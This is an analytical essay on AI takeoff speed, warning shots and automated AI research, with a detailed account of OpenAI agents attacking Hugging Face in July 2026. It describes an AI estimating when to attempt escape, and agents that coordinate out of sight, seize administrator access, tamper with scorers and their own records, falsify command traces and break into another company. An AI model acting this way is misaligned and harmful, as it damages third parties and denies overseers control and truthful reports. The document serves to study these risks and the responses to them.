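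The AI also has to estimate its own chances. If it is excellent at programming but poor at predicting how people will respond, it could easily overestimate p and act too soon. If it suspects a test, it may underestimate p and wait too long. Suppose q is 0.95 and the AI sees an opportunity that, if real, would give it a 6% chance of escape, which is above the 4.5% threshold. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that the opportunity is a test, its estimate falls to 3% and it waits. So a model that often suspects tests might cause fewer early failures, but its developers would not know whether it was aligned or just cautious.

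Many failures may not involve an AI weighing its chances now against its chances later. A model that cheats on a programming task because training rewarded cheating makes no such calculation, so it could give itself away even when a patient AI would have stayed quiet.

### Would similar AIs all stay quiet?

The calculation treats replacement as a total loss, but the AI may mind being replaced less if its successor has similar aims. Let r be the value of replacement to the AI, on a scale from 0 for failure to 1 for success. Waiting is then worth (1 − q)P + qr. With P = 0.9, q = 0.95 and r = 0.5, this comes to 0.045 + 0.475 = 0.52. The AI would need a 52% chance of success to justify acting, compared with 4.5% when replacement was worth nothing.

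AI safety researchers argued about this around 2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. One of them expected advanced AIs to be very alike, because companies would copy the same systems, build new models from old ones and use similar training. If the first advanced AI was misaligned and good at hiding it, the others probably would be too. None would need to hurry, since any replacement would have much the same goals. They could all wait for the best moment and act together, so people might never see one try and fail.

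Another researcher replied that AIs with the same basic design could end up with different aims, since companies train them further for different jobs. Humans are also very similar to one another, yet they often fail to cooperate. He saw no reason to assume that an AI with a motive to deceive would also be able to hide it. The AI could make a mistake that gave it away, a researcher could demonstrate that it was misaligned, or another AI could expose it.

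He also argued that the AIs could go from hardly deceiving anyone to carrying out a perfect joint plan only if their joint abilities jumped suddenly. A third participant disagreed, arguing that taking over the world, deceiving people and judging whether a takeover would work are separate skills that could all improve gradually. If AIs became good at deception and judgement first, they would wait until they were strong enough, and their first attempt would probably succeed. One reply is that AIs might also lie about small things, where they have less reason to wait until they are certain to win, and people could catch them then.

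Copies of one model seem the most likely to stay quiet together, because they start with the same aims and tend to have the same reasons to wait. The argument is weaker for models from rival companies, because each might expect another company's AI to take control first and so have a reason to act early.

The two researchers disagreed partly about what counts as a warning shot. One meant a failure that killed someone or cost millions of dollars, because only that would alarm people. The other counted anything that might persuade experts, including problems that developers find during training. His example was an AI in a boat-racing game that learned to go in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Small warnings like this are very likely, and many have already happened, but a warning that the public cannot ignore is much less certain.

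### Would people use a warning well?

An essay posted online in 2026 argued that the old expectation of no warning had become less plausible, and that people should prepare for warning shots. It cited frequent retraining, which gives a misaligned model a reason to act early. Models are also very good at some things and bad at others, so one might attempt a plan that depends on a skill it lacks. If progress slows or stalls, there will be more time for something to go wrong before any AI is strong enough to take over. Laboratories had already seen models deceive people in tests, and later that year, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a failure that people outside the laboratories could see.

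The author thought a visible failure could change politics as well as beliefs. Governments find it much easier to act on a danger that has already caused harm than on one nobody has experienced. But they might draw the wrong conclusion from the failure, especially if its cause is unclear.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. On their book's website, they answer *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) with "Maybe", but they doubt any warning would be clear. They think a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker AI. Companies could then say the problem had nothing to do with superintelligence. For example, if a terrorist tricked an AI into helping make a biological weapon, companies might argue that the world needed smarter AI that was harder to trick.

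Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies could learn enough from a failure. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They understood the spacecraft well enough to fix it, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares say, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. Even if the developers could trace the behaviour to a particular mistake in training, they would still be far from knowing what the model is aiming at.

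Yudkowsky and Soares give the COVID pandemic as an example of a wasted warning. Scientists still disagree about whether it began with a laboratory leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Such research was largely continuing in August 2025. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some American officials had already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an opportunity.

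If these examples are a good guide, a shock mostly helps people who already have a plan, whether or not the plan fits what happened. That makes preparation more important, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the 2026 essay on this. The essay suggests making predictions and commitments before anyone knows which company a failure will embarrass. For instance, a government could decide now that if a model copies itself outside its developer's control, the developer must stop using that model until outside investigators finish their work. The company would then find it harder to explain the incident away.

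Preparing for warning shots also has risks. People who expect a failure to help their cause may be tempted to exaggerate weak evidence, or even to cause an incident themselves. According to the essay, any serious work on the subject should explicitly discourage both. One reader worried that if safety researchers raise the alarm over every strange lab result, fewer people may listen when a model does something dangerous.

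## How fast AI research is speeding itself up

The faster AI improves after a warning, the less time people have to act on it. Yudkowsky had to argue from human evolution because no AI in 2013 could do much AI research. By 2026 AI was doing a substantial share of this research at the largest companies, so researchers could start to measure directly how much AI speeds up its own development. If the fast-takeoff view is right, progress should speed up as AI takes over more of the research, and keep speeding up once people no longer contribute.

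### A race between more researchers and harder problems

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson modelled this loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed the same. All progress would then have to come from software, in which they include training methods, data, model design and the programs around the model. They use the term "software intelligence explosion" for the case where this progress gets faster and faster.

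Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If it takes three times as many, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, and the four AIs that follow need four and a half months to write the next 18. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing.

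If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the two AIs write the next three papers in a month and a half, and the doubling after that takes just over a month. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the model infinitely many fit into eight months.

The two cases differ in what Eth and Davidson call the returns to software research. This is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If the returns are exactly one, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but there are also twice as many AIs to do it, so the pace stays the same. With returns above one, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and progress accelerates. The returns are about 0.6 in the first example and 1.7 in the second. In general, each doubling takes this many times as long as the one before:

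2^(1/returns − 1)

Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months when they wrote. They guess that full automation might shorten this to a month or two at first. If the first doubling takes one month, their model gives the following results.

| Returns to software research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Improvement in software after a year |
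|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | Between 8-fold and 16-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | Between 32-fold and 64-fold |
| 1 | The same | About 4,000-fold |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long | No limit after 5.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | No limit after 3.4 months |

Software progress can be fast for a while even if it eventually fizzles out. With returns of 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to what leading AI systems were gaining each year from software and hardware together. But this improvement would start from an AI that could already do all AI research.

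### Are the returns above one?

Researchers can estimate the returns to research effort before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles three times while total effort doubles twice, the returns are 1.5.

The research group Epoch AI made this comparison for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson thought these figures were too low for AI as a whole, because they leave out new abilities and most of the improvements that developers make after the main training run. They settled on a range of 1 to 4.

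They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Perhaps researchers found better algorithms mainly because they could run more and larger experiments each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the computing power bottleneck. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers might design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But nobody has seen how well AI research does when computing power stays fixed, so the size of the bottleneck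 is still a guess.

The model's final range, from a quick fizzle to an explosion within months, is too wide to predict which will happen. The forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the existing estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models. It finds the evidence for returns above one suggestive but very uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments, such as a company giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. One reader replied that it would be more useful to study what stops AI from doing the remaining research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty in learning on the job, and to measure how fast these weaknesses are shrinking.

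Davidson and Tom Houlden are among the people who take the idea of a software intelligence explosion most seriously. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), they put the chance that one would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance that it would fit in more than ten years' progress at only about 20%.

### Why the length of a generation matters

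Ord's equation for self-improvement, dA/dt = k·Aʳ, describes the same feedback loop, but Eth and Davidson also use the letter r, for the returns to software research. The two numbers are different. In Ord's equation, r is the power to which the AI's current ability is raised, and the conversion is

r = 2 − 1/returns

Returns of 3 therefore correspond to an r of about 1.67, and returns of 0.7 to an r of about 0.57. The threshold for acceleration is 1 on both scales, so the two are easy to confuse.

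Ord also breaks r down into parts that economists use in models of growth:

r = 1 + λ − β

Here β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much more research gets done when the number of researchers doubles. λ is 1 if output also doubles and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. Eth and Davidson's example leaves out duplication, so λ is 1 and β is 1 divided by the returns. If the returns are 2, β is 0.5, and progress accelerates only if λ is above 0.5. Duplication could be a bigger problem for AI researchers than for human ones, because a million copies of one model might well keep producing the same ideas.

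When r is above 1, the AI's ability in the equation becomes infinite by a fixed date. Ord's main objection is that the equation assumes every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new AI before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that ability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit in before that date.

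If each generation of an AI takes three months and is twice as capable as the last, the AI becomes 16 times as capable after four generations, or one year. After ten years, it is about a trillion times as capable.

If the first generation takes six months, the next three, the next one and a half, and so on, the times add up to 12 months, so capability in this model grows without limit within a year. But most of the growth comes at the end. With less than two weeks left, the AI is only 32 times as capable as it was at the start. The tenth generation has to take under nine hours, and the twentieth about 30 seconds.

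If each generation of AI takes a fixed time, larger improvements cannot make its ability infinite by any date. An AI with an ability of 2 that squared its ability every three months would reach 65,536 after a year, and the number would soon be too long to print, but it would always be finite. Shortening the generations isn't always enough either. If they took 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months, and so on, with each lasting six months divided by its number in the sequence, the times would approach zero but their total would grow without limit, so only a finite number of generations would come before any given date.

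Ord concludes that growth could easily be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity. Such growth could still be dangerous. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, and the generation time falls from six months to three, then to one and a half, and then stays at one month. In the first year the AI becomes 16 times as capable, the same as if every generation had taken three months. In the second year it improves by another factor of about 4,000. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, with many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

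### What would stop the real process

The largest AI models take months to train, so training time is the most obvious limit on how quickly one generation can follow another. Eth and Davidson think it would delay an intelligence explosion without necessarily preventing one. If AI researchers made training 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. Companies would also have good reason to choose shorter training runs if a model was likely to be out of date within weeks.

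Ord accepts that such improvements would shorten the loop but doubts they could continue for long. Some parts of AI development also take much longer to improve than others. Replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and divide up tasks, in seconds. But an AI that only rewrote its scaffolding would soon run out of useful changes, because the model itself would be no more capable.

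Progress would also slow as software approached the best that could run on the available chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason why this limit should lie just above human ability, and note that the earlier AI automates research, the more room for improvement is likely to remain. Ord agrees there may be plenty of room but adds that AI could get stuck long before reaching the limits of intelligence. For example, it may lack training data about things that people know but never write down. It may also stop improving sooner on tasks where a computer can't check the answer.

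People could also interrupt the process. Eth and Davidson compare this to the COVID pandemic, when governments brought in restrictions as cases rose and dropped them as cases fell. A similar response to AI might keep its growth fairly steady. OpenAI has already tried something like this on a small scale. It stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research computers. In August it restricted its most capable model, Astra, to more secure computers. The computing power going to models of that class fell by 59% the following week, but researchers offset about 85% of that fall by using more for other models. The restrictions slowed work on Astra but hardly changed the total amount of this kind of research.

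### What AI companies measured in 2026

The figures on Astra come from OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026). In the same post, OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

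By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the humans. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. They were asking each other for less technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

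These numbers show that researchers were using AI much more, but they don't measure how much research sped up. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI never showed that 3.1 times as much working time produced 3.1 times as much science. The company's computing power had also grown, which by itself would have let researchers run more experiments. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures might suggest, because the tasks that AI does badly will take up more and more of people's time.

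People still guided the agents a good deal. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' work was high-level planning, such as deciding which ideas to pursue.

Two months later, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) leads with the 46% success rate mentioned earlier, which is for tasks that take a person two to four hours. The rate varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time when writing complex code for running finished models.

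The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent, which could bias the figure in either direction. Researchers may avoid giving agents tasks that seem hopeless, which would make the agents look better. They may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Spending is easier to interpret. OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year but was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at customer prices. A company that spends this much presumably finds it useful.

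Anthropic reported that by August 2026, AI was doing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This is closer to the evidence needed to support the fast view, because it measures work that people have largely handed over.

A rough estimate of the speedup assumes that AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does 1% of the work, research goes 1.01 times as fast as before, and if it does 26%, research goes 1.35 times as fast.

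| Share of research that AI does | Speed of research compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few percent of research. So a company could automate half of its research and see only a modest effect, then speed up dramatically as it automated the rest. The calculation leaves out work AI does that nobody would have done otherwise, as well as delays from chip shortages. But it suggests why Anthropic's figure could rise so quickly without AI progress suddenly becoming much faster.

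It is also hard to predict how the figure will change. If it keeps rising by five percentage points a month, it will reach 100% near the end of 2027. If it had kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have reached 100% in October 2026. Both dates are too early if the final tasks are much harder to automate than the first quarter of tasks, which they may be.

Even a direct measure of AI's ability would be hard to interpret. Ord warns that the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. For example, if a chess program's rating rises by the same number of points each year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

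None of the companies' figures directly measures whether AI is getting better at improving AI. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an AI agent's skill at its tasks and its ability to produce further improvements. A company could keep using the same methods to produce better and better coding agents. The feedback loop gets stronger only if those agents also find better methods.

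### A warning from researchers inside and outside the companies

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) argues that automating AI research could compress years of progress into "months or less", and asks heads of government to prepare for this. Its authors include Alan Chan, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

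Chan and colleagues argue that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, while a company that had automated this work could run the equivalent of millions. These AI researchers would then help build better ones. Chan and colleagues think preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate.

The comparison between thousands and millions depends on how long each AI has to think. Eth and Davidson reach similar numbers because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company can use its training computers to run a very large number of copies. But they add that the first fully automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people.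 Better software would reduce the computing needed, so this is mostly a reason to expect a slower start.

The GovAI paper also has to rely on figures that companies publish about themselves. It recommends that governments place auditors inside the leading companies and make the companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast that research is progressing and whether AI takes part in important research decisions. It also suggests a limit on how fast AI ability grows. That month, Pachocki separately called for mandatory safety rules and hoped AI companies would voluntarily slow down, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

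People who run this research are among those giving the warning, which is significant because they can see results that outsiders can't and are asking for restrictions on their own companies. But the people closest to a fast-moving technology can easily overestimate how long a trend will last, and describing a product as powerful enough to need new laws can also impress investors. Their warning is a good reason for outsiders to ask for the data, but it can't replace the missing measurements of what happens when AI does research without people.

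### Months, years or neither

The 2026 evidence offers little support for a takeoff that lasts only days. Companies still need months to train their largest models, and agents working alone fail more than half the time on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Nobody has shown that AI can shorten the whole cycle of designing, training and testing a model to anything like a day. A sudden discovery of the kind Byrnes imagines would change this, but the companies' figures don't measure how likely that is.

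The share of work that AI does has risen quickly. This is weaker evidence than a measured speed-up in progress would be, but it still counts against the idea that AI research will stay at its old pace for decades. It is much less help in deciding between a takeoff that lasts months and one that lasts years, because Christiano's version of slow takeoff also predicts that AI will speed up AI research before it can do all of it. Both views predict a year like 2026, and they differ mainly on what will happen once people no longer slow the process down.

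If a company automates all of its AI research, a takeoff within months is a serious possibility according to Eth and Davidson's estimates, but their range also includes a fizzle followed by years of slower progress. In the scenario "AI 2027", AI research also speeds up sharply once AI can do it alone. The evidence is too weak to say that months are more likely than years, or to plan as though years were guaranteed.

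More of the same data may not settle the question. Ord shows that observers can't tell from growth over a limited period whether it will keep accelerating. An AI whose ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be improving alarmingly fast, but it would not reach infinity by any fixed date even if the pattern continued for ever. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. If those times fell from months to weeks while each new model still brought a large improvement, the case for a takeoff within months would be much stronger.

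## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

OpenAI paused training in July 2026 after its own AI agents attacked another company. Over several days, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. They were taking a test of their hacking skills, and most of them were trying to find out how OpenAI would score it.

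Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

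### A test with impossible tasks

The test was called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a particular weakness. The agent must use that weakness to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, which proves that it succeeded. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards during the test to measure everything its models could do.

Many of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. It is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness in a program is serious enough to let anyone in, and for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs it was not. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

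About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Each agent had its own task and sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open internet access. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from one shared internal service, where they could see traces of each other's activity.

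### The signs OpenAI missed

Agents had been leaving each other notes on this service since 12 May, when one of them asked for a file it needed for a training task. By the end of May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had seen signs of both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

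A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. This time, responders found that agents had obtained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders overseeing the response did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

Different people had therefore seen different parts of the problem. The repairs closed the route agents had used in June to get administrator access, but OpenAI then gave the same model the same impossible tasks.

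### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut that produced the correct flag for any task. But some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent the next few days trying to get past the check they expected.

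The agents divided the work into projects, such as replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the records of their own work and interfering with the scoring. One agent, which had an unusually large allowance of computing time, took over the notes of the agent that had started the board. It became the main organiser, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing each other's plans, but these did not always work. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before it went ahead.

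The attack grew out of this search for information about the scorer. The agents thought that data on Hugging Face might include earlier attempts at similar tests. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. Early on Saturday, 11 July, the same agent got private data out of a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also took four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. About 700 agents took part.

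The agents' motive seemed simpler at first. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they were looking for the test answers. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* had also assumed this, but corrected it after the independent investigation because the agents already had the answers.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By the model's count, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, 66 wanted credentials or computers that might be useful later, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, but the results fit what the agents spent their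 time on.

### Why agents gave up their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, an agent might shut down the program it was supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If that didn't happen, the agent would almost certainly fail.

The organisers looked for volunteers with little to lose. Many agents had already seen the shortcut answer and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. Others had almost used up their computing time. Suppose such an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. If it gives up its own chance to run the experiment, the group loses 0.02 expected passes and gains three. An agent that cared only about its own score would still refuse, because it would get nothing in return.

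The agents therefore had to be somewhat inclined to help one another, and their reasoning often showed that they were. An agent with a lot of computing time left hesitated to end its run early, then concluded that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that a sacrifice was "rational". Another promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It went ahead after a third agent told it that the result would save hundreds of others. Agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and they rarely tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

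OpenAI thinks this behaviour began in training, where it had taught models to work together on some tasks, and then spread to tasks they were supposed to do alone. This is plausible, but the outside investigators did not examine the training. Agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. In one case, an agent stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's computers was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation.

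Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person. These objections hardly slowed the group down. No agent tried to warn a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

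### Who noticed

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, from a combination of signals flagged by its security system, which uses a language model to pick out serious signals from the daily noise. On Monday 13 July, the company locked out the remaining agents.

Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, which did not know whose system it was. Staff had used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job they said would usually take days. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. Staff then used a Chinese model on the company's own computers. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests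 that the weekend had slowed its response.

OpenAI took a week longer. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity on its own research computers. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. This showed that the companies had been investigating the same attack, which OpenAI announced the next day.

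OpenAI could have found out much sooner, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. The company already used AI monitors to read such reasoning during much of its training, but it had not applied them to these tests, and nobody was reading what the agents wrote. When OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In the terms of the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel, the agents stumbled, since they were skilled hackers but made little effort to hide from people.

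### How far anyone contained the attack

The attack was not contained, because the agents had moved from OpenAI's computers into Hugging Face's before anyone stopped them.

People's efforts to stop the attack were not the main reason it ended either. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended these runs, but they don't know what. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the shutdown was probably not a response to it. The agents had also found little that would help them with the scorer, and the main organiser of the scoring projects had apparently lost interest in Hugging Face. Activity was already much lower when the company locked out the remaining agents.

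Hugging Face contained what remained of the attack. Nobody knows whether it could have contained all 700 agents as easily, or how much more the agents would have taken if they had kept running through the weekend.

Between 13 and 19 July, the agents worked their way further into OpenAI's own systems and gained full administrator control of a group of research computers. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, in a separate test, found material that the earlier agents had left behind. They used it to regain administrator access to the service that OpenAI had rebuilt two weeks before, even though many of the earlier agents had stopped running a week earlier.

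On 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the research model and closely related models. On 29 July, it found one more. OpenAI had set up this version itself, and it was not known to be hiding, yet finding it took more than a week. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

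### What the investigation could not settle

Wijk and colleagues spent two days at OpenAI at the end of July and returned twice in August because the first sets of records were incomplete. They ended up with about 1,300 agent transcripts, which they estimate cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable.

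The investigators' conclusions about motives are less certain. Nobody could read so much material in six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, read it, using about $400,000 worth of free computing. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule this out.

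In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though they might have missed subtler ones.

The agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and it excluded the questions of how the agents came to behave this way, whether they would have done something worse, and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that, in some editorial decisions, they considered the risk that companies would refuse such investigations in future.

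The most important gap in the public record is the week after 13 July, when agents took control of OpenAI's research computers. Only OpenAI has described that week, and only briefly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that the public evidence does not rule out that agents set up a lasting rogue deployment or copied their own model out of the company. He doubts that they did, and nobody has published evidence of it.

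### Halfway to a takeover, or chasing a score?

Cotra later wrote, in a personal post quoted by Platformer, that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant a takeover that begins with agents gaining control of the AI company. She compared the incident with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or look up an answer. In July, over a thousand agents worked together for days on projects that continued after individual agents had stopped. She thinks there may not be another warning this clear if the next group of agents takes more care to hide from people.

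Others think the agents were only trying to do well in a test. OpenAI initially said they had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". According to Forlini, Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face noticed that whenever the agent used a command that could destroy something on the company's cloud service, it ran the command as a simulation, and he concluded that it "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' attempts to alter their records were aimed at the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people.

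The evidence about motives supports this second reading. The agents showed no interest in power for its own sake, and most of them would probably have stopped if they had known the shortcut answer was enough. OpenAI also found that the model was over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the test when it ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

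Even if the agents were only pursuing a score, they were still misaligned, and the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same if they had wanted to take over the world. Wanting a better score also gave them reasons to collect credentials, gain control of computers and falsify records, as an AI seeking power would. Cotra told Axios that they resembled students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it. A simple wish for a high score also doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chance of one.

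Cotra's figure is harder to assess because nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. Her argument depends on another jump, to agents that want to stay hidden inside a company for a long time. The July agents were closer to being able to do this than to wanting to. Agents' abilities will improve with newer models, so the main uncertainty is whether those models will have longer-lasting aims.

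### Changes at OpenAI

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The training it paused in July was reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company is isolating its sandboxes more strictly. It now monitors the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

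The most useful change may be that, for the most serious alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 27 June, responders knew that agents in a test were misusing an internal service, but they let the test continue. A 30-minute limit would also have mattered on 11 July, when the agents got from one Hugging Face server to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

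These measures mostly make it harder for agents to misbehave and easier for people to notice when they do. Cotra told Axios that relying on better sandboxes alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She wants developers to find ways to train models that aren't inclined to cheat, and she wants enforceable rules for every company.

### Calls to slow down

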